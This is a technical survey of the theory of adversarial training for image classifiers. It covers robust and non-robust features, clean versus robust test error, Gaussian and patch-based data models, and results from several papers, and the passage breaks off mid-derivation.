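# Adversarial training on structured data: when it teaches robust features and when it leads to memorisation

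## Adversarial training, two kinds of test error, and artificial data

Adversarial training is a method for keeping a neural network's classifications correct when someone tampers with the input. Image classifiers need it because a change too small for a person to notice can make them misclassify an image. Images changed in this way are called adversarial examples. Standard training fits a network to unmodified training examples. Adversarial training first perturbs each example, within a set limit, to increase the network's loss (the penalty for wrong or unconfident answers), and then fits the network to the perturbed copy.

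Adversarial training can make a network resist nearly every attack on its training images, but the network is often much less robust on new images. Its robustness on new images also often declines late in training, which researchers call robust overfitting. Theorists have tried to explain this using artificial data simple enough to prove things about. They have proved that adversarial training can learn robust features of each class or memorise the random noise in the training examples, depending on details of the data and the attack.

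### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method in the form that most later work uses. Take N training examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, a network with parameters θ, and a loss L. Adversarial training then aims to

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max { L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The vector δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation radius, the largest change the attacker may make. Most image experiments measure the change in the max norm (ℓ∞), so the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. With the Euclidean norm (ℓ₂), ε instead limits the overall length of the change.

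Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. It searches for a harmful δ for each example in the current batch while θ is fixed, then takes an ordinary gradient step on θ while those perturbed inputs are fixed. Because the step changes the network, the search then starts again. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure. If the loss is continuously differentiable and the search finds the true maximum, the gradient at that maximum gives a descent direction for the whole objective. Neither condition quite holds in practice, because the common activation function ReLU, max(0, z), has a kink at zero and the search only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on their experiments, in which the loss on perturbed examples fell steadily.

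The cheapest search takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves every coordinate by ε in that direction:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

If the loss were exactly linear in the input, this would be the worst possible perturbation of its size in the max norm. Small changes in many coordinates can add up to a large change in the loss. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 coordinates. If the loss has a slope of 0.01 in each of them and ε is 8/255, the attack raises the loss by about 0.96 while changing each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range.

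Networks are not linear, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + s · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here s is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest point within ε of the original input, which in the max norm means clipping each coordinate. (Despite the word "descent" in PGD's name, the steps here increase the loss.) For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, from a random starting point within the radius. To test the search, they restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though it cannot rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss.

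The choice of attack also matters for training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the one-step attack at large radii, the networks overfitted to its narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Theorists still often analyse the simpler attack. For example, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) studies training against a single gradient step. Proofs about one-step training do not automatically carry over to PGD.

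### Clean and robust test error

A trained classifier has two error rates on new data. In a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, let the sign of the network's output f(x) be its prediction. Then

clean test error = the probability that sign f(x) ≠ y

robust test error = the probability that sign f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robust test error is never below clean test error, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged, but it can be much higher. Suppose every positive example is the point (1, 0.1), every negative example is (−1, −0.1), and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.2. A classifier that uses the sign of the second coordinate makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but its robust test error is 100% because the attacker can turn 0.1 into −0.1 and vice versa. A classifier that uses the sign of the first coordinate has zero clean and robust test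 error, because the attacker can reduce that coordinate's magnitude only from 1 to 0.8. Both classifiers have zero error on unperturbed training examples, so that error gives no reason to prefer the robust one.

Clean and robust test error can differ just as much in real networks. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with standard and adversarial training, then attacked it with ten-step PGD at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1). After standard training, clean test error was 6.19% and robust test error was 100%. After adversarial training, they were 16.49% and 56.49%, while robust error on the training images was about 6.5%. These figures come from single runs, but the gaps are large.

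For each data model, we therefore need to ask whether adversarial training lowers robust test error and whether it lowers clean test error, compared with standard training. In these CIFAR-10 runs, it lowered robust test error but not clean test error.

Computing a network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Researchers usually run an attack and count its successes, so a published robust error is a lower bound on the true error. When Yang and colleagues switched to a stronger attack, their adversarially trained network's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 43.51% to 42.11%. With artificial data, theorists can sometimes bound the effect of every possible perturbation, so their results don't depend on the strength of a particular attack.

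### Why theorists build inputs from patches

Gaussian noise has a known formula, unlike photographs of cats, but it may be too simple to stand in for them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, observed that averaging several separately trained networks raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 but did not do so in their experiments with Gaussian-like inputs. They concluded that the theory needed data with more structure.

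The construction divides each input into patches, each a vector of d numbers. A few patches carry a class feature, and the rest carry noise or faint traces of other features. This mimics how a convolutional network processes a photograph, applying the same small filters to every region. In a photograph of a cat, the whiskers fill a few regions and the background fills the others. A 64 × 64 colour image cut into 4 × 4 squares gives 256 patches of 48 numbers each.

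The construction also requires filtering out small traces of irrelevant features, which a network can do but simpler methods cannot. Allen-Zhu and Li use k² patches for k classes, and each patch may contain traces of size up to k^(−1.5). When k = 100, a linear classifier adds up 10,000 traces of up to 0.001 each, so their total can reach 10 and swamp a true signal of about 1. If a network cubes each small response before adding them, the total is at most 0.00001.

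*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with only two patches. A fair coin flip decides the label y. The signal patch is αyu, where u is a fixed unit vector and α is the strength of the feature. The noise patch ξ is Gaussian, with noise level σ in each coordinate, and is perpendicular to u. In high dimension d, almost every noise patch has a length close to σ√d, so the signal-to-noise ratio α/(σ√d) is approximately the length of the signal patch divided by the length of the noise patch.

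The noise doesn't help predict the label of a new input, but it is almost unique to each training example. In 10,000 dimensions, the inner product of two independent noise patches is typically about a hundredth of the squared length of either one, so a filter that points along one example's noise responds strongly to that example and hardly at all to any other. When d exceeds N, as Cao and colleagues note, a classifier can memorise the training set by fitting every label from the noise alone, and its predictions on new inputs are then random.

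The great convenience of the model is that one can look at the weights and see which of the two has happened. Each step of gradient descent adds to a filter some multiple of the patches in the training data. At any moment, then, a filter w is its random starting value w₀ plus a share of the feature and a share of each example's noise:

w = w₀ ± γ · u/α + Σᵢ ρᵢ · ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

The sign depends on which class's score the filter contributes to. Projecting the filter onto the signal patch gives roughly γ, which measures feature learning, and projecting it onto the noise of example i gives roughly ρᵢ, which measures memorisation of that example. Training loss is low both when some γ is large and every ρᵢ is small, and when some ρᵢ are large and every γ is small, but test loss is low in the first case and high in the second.

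Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, raise the same projections to the power q that appears in the activation function and sum them over all filters. This gives a total U for the feature and a total Vᵢ for the noise in example i. Up to a constant factor, the score by which the network favours the right label on that example is α^q U + Vᵢ. The two terms show how much the feature and the noise each contribute to a correct answer.

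*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the two-patch layout but lets the noise distribution differ between classes, based on evidence that it does in real datasets.

### Three meanings of "separable"

Papers in this area use "separable" for three different properties, and a theorem that assumes one of them may fail when only another holds.

Classes are well separated when every point of one lies more than 2ε from every point of the other, so an attacker who can move each example by up to ε can never push a positive and a negative example to the same place. Classes are linearly separable when a flat boundary divides them. Features are separable when they point in mutually orthogonal directions, which lets a filter's projections show cleanly which feature it has learned. If two features met at an angle of 60 degrees, a filter pointing straight at one would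 also have a projection of half its length onto the other. In Li and Li's 2024 model, each feature has its own coordinate axis.

Classes can be linearly separable without being well separated, and vice versa. On a number line, the points 0.1 and −0.1 with opposite labels are linearly separable, but at ε = 0.2 they are not well separated, and no classifier can be robust on both. If the positive examples are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negative ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the classes are well separated at the same ε, but no straight line divides them. Classes with both properties can still need a nonlinear boundary under attack, because every line that divides the points may cut through at least one of the squares of radius ε around them. Orthogonal features guarantee neither property, because an attacker can erase a feature of strength 0.05 even if it is orthogonal to all the others.

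Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes lie in four datasets of real images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the max norm.

| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance ÷ ε |
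|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

Every ratio is above 2, so each dataset's classes are well separated at these radii. MNIST's classes are well separated even at the radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures depend on light cleaning. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, and a few more from Restricted ImageNet, because they were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels.

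Separation of this kind implies that a robust classifier exists. One such classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If the classes lie more than 2ε apart, an example that the attacker has moved by at most ε is still within ε of its own class and more than ε from any other, so this classifier has zero robust test error. However, it does not provide a practical way to train a model, because it needs the distance to every possible member of each class, including images that nobody has collected. The measurements also do not establish that the classes are separated beyond these datasets. Yang and colleagues concede this, but argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since they found none between the test and training sets.

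A robust classifier may exist but require an impractically large network. Li and Li (2025) proved that for some well-separated distributions, a moderate-sized network can have low clean test error, while every ReLU network has substantial robust test error unless its number of parameters grows exponentially with the input dimension. This is a worst-case result and gives no particular reason to think photographs behave this way. Even in milder cases, the distance between classes only roughly predicts robust accuracy. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares variants of MNIST rescaled to have equal distances between classes. In one comparison, robust accuracy was 91.3% on smoothed digits and 94.6% and 98.6% on the other two versions.

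Network size does not seem to limit robust accuracy on the benchmarks. Yang and colleagues deliberately trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with access to the test images, and its robust accuracy on those images reached 99.99%. Adversarial training of the same architecture on the training images alone gave the 43.51% reported above.

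## Linear classifiers on Gaussian data

A linear classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the input coordinates weighted by w. A formula gives the worst perturbation for these classifiers, so there is no need to search for it with PGD, which might miss it.

Theorists call the product y⟨w, x⟩ the margin of an example. It is positive when the classifier is right. After a perturbation δ, the margin becomes

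y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ + y⟨w, δ⟩

Only the last term depends on δ, so the attacker makes that term as negative as possible. In the max norm the attacker can choose each coordinate of δ separately. The best choice is δⱼ = −ε · y · sign(wⱼ), which lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|. Over all coordinates the loss is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the Euclidean norm the best choice is to move straight against w, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. In general the attacker can subtract ε‖w‖\*, where the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of ⟨w, δ⟩ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, give this derivation for every ℓp norm. The result is

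worst margin within the radius = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖\*

With w = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and y = +1, the margin is 7. At ε = 0.5, a max-norm attacker reduces it to 3.5 and a Euclidean attacker to 4.5. The difference can grow with dimension, because ‖w‖₁ can be up to √d times ‖w‖₂, or about 55 times for an image with 3,072 coordinates.

The usual losses fall as the margin rises, so the attacker's best perturbation is the same for all of them. Adversarial training therefore needs no inner maximisation and amounts to training on the reduced margin. The fast gradient sign method finds this perturbation in one step, so one-step training is no different from training with PGD.

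Gaussian data makes the error rates just as explicit. Suppose inputs of class y have mean yμ and independent noise of level σ in each coordinate. The margin is then Gaussian with mean ⟨w, μ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so

robust test error = Φ( −(⟨w, μ⟩ − ε‖w‖\*) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean test error.

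### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a model of this kind in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to argue that making a classifier robust can lower its clean accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is Gaussian with mean βy and standard deviation 1, where β is small.

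When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and β = 0.03, a single weak coordinate predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak coordinates has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it predicts the label correctly 99.87% of the time. The strong coordinate is right 95% of the time, so a classifier trained only for clean accuracy should rely on the weak ones.

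A max-norm attacker can shift every weak coordinate by ε in the wrong direction at once, which also shifts their average by ε. The strong coordinate has size 1, so a small shift cannot change its sign.

| Perturbation radius ε | Accuracy from the average of the weak features | Accuracy from the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
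| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that once ε reaches 2β, no classifier can combine the two kinds of feature to achieve both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy. At that radius, the attacker can subtract 2βy from every weak feature, which gives the weak features of a positive example the same distribution as those of a negative example.

Let r be the probability that a classifier follows the strong feature when the weak features come from the opposite class's distribution. Let q be the probability that it predicts against both when they agree. On clean inputs the two agree with probability p and disagree with probability 1 − p, in which case the strong feature is wrong. Under attack the weak features always point to the wrong class. This gives

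clean error = p·q + (1 − p)·r

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)·q + p·r

Following the strong feature more often therefore adds p to robust accuracy for every 1 − p that it adds to clean error. No classifier can gain more robust accuracy per unit of clean error, so robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times clean error. At p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the limit, with 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

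More data would not help, because the bound holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. The most accurate classifier on clean inputs is necessarily fragile.

Tsipras and colleagues also worked out which classifier standard and adversarial training each find when the model is a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier trained on the loss max(0, 1 − margin) with a penalty on large weights. For β of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975, standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2β. Adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy of p, because it puts zero weight on every weak feature.

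The closed-form attack explains the zero weights. A weight wⱼ > 0 on a weak feature adds βwⱼ to the average margin, and the attack subtracts εwⱼ. At ε = 2β, the weight lowers the average margin by βwⱼ and also adds noise. When p = 0.95, the strong feature adds 0.9w₁ on average, and the attack subtracts only εw₁. Adversarial training thus works roughly as a threshold, keeping features whose average correlation with the label exceeds ε and dropping the others.

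Tsipras and colleagues looked for this threshold in a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST, with ε = 0.2. Standard training spread weight over pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave weight only to a few strongly correlated pixels. Standard training on only those pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Some of the weak correlations may be accidents of a finite training set, so a standard classifier can learn fragile "features" that are noise.

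It's less clear that the theorem explains the clean accuracy that deep networks lose on photographs. In this model the classes overlap under attack, so no classifier is both robust and highly accurate. But Yang and colleagues found that the classes in the standard image datasets lie more than 2ε apart, which suggests that such a classifier could exist for them. Tsipras and colleagues had already suggested that even where an ideal classifier exists, the networks we can train may get some of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when adversarial training takes those features away. This conjecture about networks is plausible, but the proof does not cover it.

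### How many examples robust learning needs

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, robustness and accuracy conflict however much data is available. Schmidt and colleagues studied a model in which a robust and accurate classifier exists, and asked how many examples it takes to find one. Inputs of class y are Gaussian with mean yμ and noise level σ in each coordinate. The vector μ has length √d, so its typical coordinate has size about 1. The noise level σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

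One training example is enough for low clean error. Let the classifier's weights be w = yx, the example multiplied by its label, and suppose that d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of μ is 1 or −1. Each weight is then a signal of size 1 plus noise with standard deviation 5. On a new input, the signal adds up across the 10,000 coordinates while the noise mostly cancels, and the formula above gives a clean test error of about 0.004%.

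Now suppose a max-norm attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.5. The useful part of the margin, ⟨w, μ⟩, is about 10,000, and the attacker subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from it. The noise in the weights did no harm on clean inputs, but it is spread over thousands of coordinates and has raised ‖w‖₁ to about 40,700. The attack therefore removes about 20,300, and robust test error is almost 100%. If we average ten examples instead, the noise in each weight falls to about 1.6, the attack removes only about 7,500, and robust test error drops to about 0.4%.

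In general, averaging N examples leaves noise of σ/√N in each weight. When this noise dominates, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8dσ/√N, so the attack removes less than the signal d only if N exceeds roughly 0.64ε²σ². If σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), the required number of examples grows in proportion to ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved both halves of this. For σ up to d^(1/4)/32, averaging at least 64ε²√d examples gives robust test error of at most 1% with high probability, for radii between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. At smaller radii one example is enough. In the other direction, they drew μ at random from a standard Gaussian and showed that every learning algorithm has expected robust test error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 when

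N ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d)

This lower bound covers neural networks as well as linear classifiers, however much computing power the learner has. The proof considers an ideal Bayesian learner whose best estimate of μ after seeing the N examples is a vector m. This learner expects new positive examples to centre on m and new negative ones on −m. With few examples and a lot of noise, every coordinate of m is smaller in magnitude than ε, so the attacker can subtract m from each positive example and add it to each negative one. Both classes then centre on zero, and the training data gives the learner no way to tell them apart. On clean inputs, the small coordinates of m still add up to a reliable signal.

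Because of its constants, the lower bound is less than one example for real images with 3,072 dimensions and σ = d^(1/4), even with ε = 1. The theorem shows how the number of examples required grows with dimension, but it can't be used to estimate how many photographs a network needs.

The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on how the data are distributed. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with ε below 1 and needs only one example. They found that a similar thresholding layer reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. In their experiments on SVHN, which has more than 600,000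 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did, which is more consistent with the general finding that robustness needs more data.

### Why ℓ₂ attacks leave the direction unchanged

The examples so far used the max norm. In the Euclidean norm, much of the difference between standard and adversarial training vanishes. The dual norm of ℓ₂ is ℓ₂ itself, so the formula for robust test error on Gaussian data becomes

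Φ( −⟨w, μ⟩/(σ‖w‖₂) + ε/σ )

The attack adds the same amount, ε/σ, for every direction of w, so the direction with the lowest clean error also has the lowest robust error.

Something similar happens when gradient descent trains on a finite, linearly separable dataset. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the logistic loss by scaling up its weights, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one that makes the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example as large as possible:

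maximise over w: minᵢ yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ / ‖w‖₂

Adversarial training replaces yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ with yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₂. After division by ‖w‖₂, this subtracts ε from every example's distance to the decision boundary, whatever the direction of w. If the smallest distance is 1.0 for one direction and 0.7 for another, an attack with ε = 0.3 reduces these to 0.7 and 0.4, so the first direction is still better. Standard and adversarial training therefore converge to the same direction, as long as ε is less than the smallest distance in the best direction.

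In their 2024 paper, Li and Li treat this as a serious weakness of the linear setting. If standard training already finds the direction most robust to ℓ₂ attacks, the theory predicts that it makes classifiers robust. Real networks behave differently. For example, Yang and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network has a robust test error of 100%. I think Li and Li are right about the ℓ₂ case, because a model in which standard and adversarial training reach the same classifier cannot show what adversarial training adds to the final result.

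Adversarial training can, however, reach a large margin faster. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) proves that ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many steps to reach a large margin, while gradient descent on adversarial examples needs only polynomially many. For logistic regression, the robust training loss falls at a rate of order (ln t)²/t after t steps. The ℓ₂ formula shows why adversarial training is faster. In standard training, once a classifier separates the data with a tiny margin, growing its weights is enough to reduce the loss, and the gradients shrink before the direction of the weights has improved much. In adversarial training, growing the weights increases the loss on any example closer to the boundary than ε, so the direction has to improve first.

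### Why ℓ∞ attacks change it

A max-norm attack of size ε reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁. Divided by ‖w‖₂, this reduction depends on the direction of w. It is ε if w uses a single coordinate and ε√d if w spreads its weight evenly over all d coordinates. Adversarial training therefore favours directions that concentrate their weight on fewer coordinates.

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) gives a two-point training set on which training at ε = 0.5 converges to the direction (19, 1). An even simpler dataset leads to the same place. Put one positive example at (10, 1) and one negative example at (−10, −1). Standard training converges to the direction (10, 1). For positive weights, adversarial training maximises

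10w₁ + w₂ − 0.5(w₁ + w₂) = 9.5w₁ + 0.5w₂

over weight vectors of length 1, and the answer is the direction (9.5, 0.5), which is the same as (19, 1).

At ε = 0.5, max-norm adversarial training ends up between the standard direction and (1, 0), the direction whose boundary is farthest from the data in the max norm. It doesn't reach (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate, because the margin it maximises is still divided by the Euclidean length of w. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (2023) calls this quantity the "mix-norm margin". The second coordinate's weight falls to zero only when ε reaches 1.

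In the best robust direction for the Gaussian model, each weight is likewise proportional to the size of that coordinate's mean minus ε, or zero if that size is smaller than ε. When every coordinate of μ has the same size, as in the worked example with 10,000 dimensions, the best clean and robust directions coincide, so robustness depends only on having enough data. When some coordinates have much smaller means than others, ignoring them can improve accuracy under attack.

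So the max-norm case does show adversarial training choosing strong features over weak ones. What it lacks is any competition between good solutions to the same training problem. The training loss is convex in w, which rules out poor local minima, whereas a nonlinear network may have robust and non-robust solutions that both fit the clean training set perfectly. (Linear classifiers can still fit noisy labels when d exceeds N, which matters for benign overfitting.)

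### Exact training dynamics

The results above mostly concern the end of training, while Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, describes how the model changes throughout training. The data are a mixture of two Gaussian classes, whose noise may be stronger in some directions than in others. The model's output depends on the input only through ⟨w, x⟩, so the ℓ₂ attack again shifts ⟨w, x⟩ by at most ε‖w‖₂. Training takes one gradient step on each example and never reuses it.

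Each training run is random, but the randomness matters less as the dimension d grows. Sabelli proved that, under regularity conditions, the expected adversarial loss stays close to the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations. Over a fixed multiple of d training steps, the gap is, with very high probability, at most a constant times d^(−s) for any s below 1/2. Solving the equations therefore gives the approximate learning curve without simulating training.

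The clearest results are for least squares, where the model predicts a number and pays half the squared error. If R is the expected clean loss and the inputs come from a single Gaussian centred at zero, the expected adversarial loss is

R + ε · √(2/π) · √(2R) · ‖w‖₂ + (ε²/2) · ‖w‖₂²

The last term is an ordinary ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The middle term depends on the current error as well as on the weights. Sabelli showed that together the terms act like standard least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both change during training. Both depend on the ratio of the weights' length to the typical prediction error, ‖w‖₂/√(2R). At ε = 0.5, a ratio of 0.2 gives an effective penalty of about 2.1 and leaves the learning rate almost unchanged, while a ratio of 5 gives a penalty of about 0.11 and roughly triples the learning rate. The match is approximate because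 the random part of the updates differs slightly.

If the ratio converges, the weights converge to the ridge regression solution for the final value of the penalty, λ. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance v, training keeps a fraction v/(v + λ) of the true weight. With λ = 0.1, it keeps 91% of the weight where the variance is 1 but only 9% where the variance is 0.01. An ℓ₂ attack therefore changes the limit in regression, although it left the direction of the weights unchanged for classifiers on separable data. In regression, scaling up the weights changes the predictions, so training cannot avoid the penalty that way.

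Sabelli also found that adversarial least squares is harder to tune. With noiseless labels, standard least squares has a range of constant learning rates that bring the weights steadily closer to the optimum, but no constant rate guarantees this under attack. The standard updates stop at the optimum because every example has zero error there, whereas each perturbed example still has some error at the adversarial optimum, so the updates keep moving the weights away unless the learning rate shrinks.

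Because every step uses a fresh example, the learner has no fixed training set to memorise, so these equations cannot produce robust overfitting.

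## Strong rare features against weak common ones

Li and Li (2024) built a model in which the same training problem has two competing solutions, unlike with linear classifiers. A small nonlinear network can fit the training data using either strong features that appear in a few patches or weak features that appear in many. An attacker can erase only the weak features. Li and Li prove that standard training learns the weak features and adversarial training learns the strong ones.

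### Evidence from photographs

The model formalises a claim about real images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they learn patterns that really do predict the class but that small perturbations can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels y = ±1, they compare two averages:

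usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

usefulness under attack = E[ min { y · f(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } ]

A feature with positive usefulness is robust if its usefulness stays positive under attack, and non-robust if it becomes negative. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, a weak coordinate has a usefulness of about β, which falls to about β − ε under attack.

To test the claim, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set. For each image x, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network, then gave it x's label. Standard training on these rebuilt images produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on ordinary test images. When they matched activations in a standard network instead, training on the resulting images again gave good clean accuracy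 but almost no robustness. A network's fragility therefore depends on the features in its training data, and not only on the training method.

In a second experiment, they perturbed each image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled it as that class. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained new networks on this set and tested them on unmodified, correctly labelled images.

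| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The last row is the most convincing. If every perturbed dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats, so its accuracy on the test set must come from something else. With random targets, the perturbation might also add a trace of the target's robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement in which this leakage accounted for a small amount of accuracy.

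These experiments show that non-robust features exist and that networks use them, but not that every adversarial example relies on them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

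Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two Gaussian classes whose noise is stronger in some directions than in others. The standard classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance v, so it relies heavily on low-variance directions, even if the means there are tiny. Against a small ℓ₂ attack, adversarial training learns the same means but replaces v with

v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4)

where c is larger for stronger attacks. If two directions have equal means and variances of 0.01 and 1, the standard weights are in the ratio 100 to 1. At c = 0.1 the ratio is about 9 to 1. So even an ℓ₂ attack changes the direction of the weights when the noise is uneven.

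### A patch model with both kinds of feature

Li and Li's inputs belong to one of k classes and consist of several patches of d numbers. Class y has a robust feature u_y and a non-robust feature v_y. All 2k features have length 1 and lie along different coordinate axes. Each patch carries one of the true class's two features, plus Gaussian noise ξ:

strong patch = α u_y + ξ

weak patch = β v_y + ξ

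The noise typically has length σ√d, about the same as β, so a weak patch looks much like noise. Li and Li compare strong patches to a cat's ears and weak ones to traces of fur texture in the background.

The strengths must satisfy two conditions. First, ε must be larger than β and much smaller than α, so that an attacker can erase a weak feature but only reduce a strong one. Second, there must be enough weak patches that the sum of β³ over them is much larger than the sum of α³ over the strong patches. In Li and Li's simulation, each input has one strong patch with α = 2 and fifteen weak patches with β = 1, and ε is 1.2.

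The network computes a score for each class i by applying that class's filters to every patch and adding up the responses:

F_i(X) = Σ_r Σ_p h(⟨w_{i,r}, x_p⟩)

Here h is a smoothed ReLU, equal to zero for negative z, z³/(3c²) from zero up to a threshold c, and z − 2c/3 above c. Training changes only the filters w. If all of class i's filters are long enough, the training loss is close to zero whether they all point along v_i or all point along u_i. The clean loss therefore doesn't favour either direction, and the outcome depends on which one gradient descent finds first.

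### The two theorems

Both theorems assume that d is large and that the number of training examples N is polynomial in d. Training starts from small random weights and runs for a number of steps that is polynomial in d, divided by the learning rate. With high probability, according to Theorem 4.3, standard training then gives a network with four properties:

1. It classifies every training example correctly.
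2. Its error on new inputs tends to zero as d grows, even after someone deletes all the strong features from them.
3. Its clean test error tends to zero.
4. Its robust test error tends to 100%.

The attack behind the fourth property replaces βv_y with εv_{y′} in every weak patch, where y′ is a randomly chosen wrong class, and leaves the strong patches unchanged. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights, so the same perturbation fools every network that standard training produces on this data. This fits a finding of Ilyas and colleagues, who trained five architectures on images perturbed against one standard network. The architectures that learned more from those images were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples made for that network.

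Theorem 4.4 describes adversarial training with the same data and architecture:

1. The network classifies every training example correctly under every perturbation within ε.
2. Its error on new inputs tends to zero even after someone deletes all the weak features.
3. Its robust test error tends to zero.

Standard training already brings clean test error close to zero here, so adversarial training cannot reduce it much, and the claimed gain is entirely in robust error. Because both methods have almost no clean error on this data, the model also can't explain why adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy on photographs.

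### How standard training picks the weak feature

During training, each filter for class i stays close to A·u_i + B·v_i. The coefficient A measures how much of the strong feature it has learned, and B how much of the weak one. Early on, when all responses are below the threshold c, one step of standard training changes them as follows:

A ← A + η′ · A² · (sum of α³ over strong patches)

B ← B + η′ · B² · (sum of β³ over weak patches)

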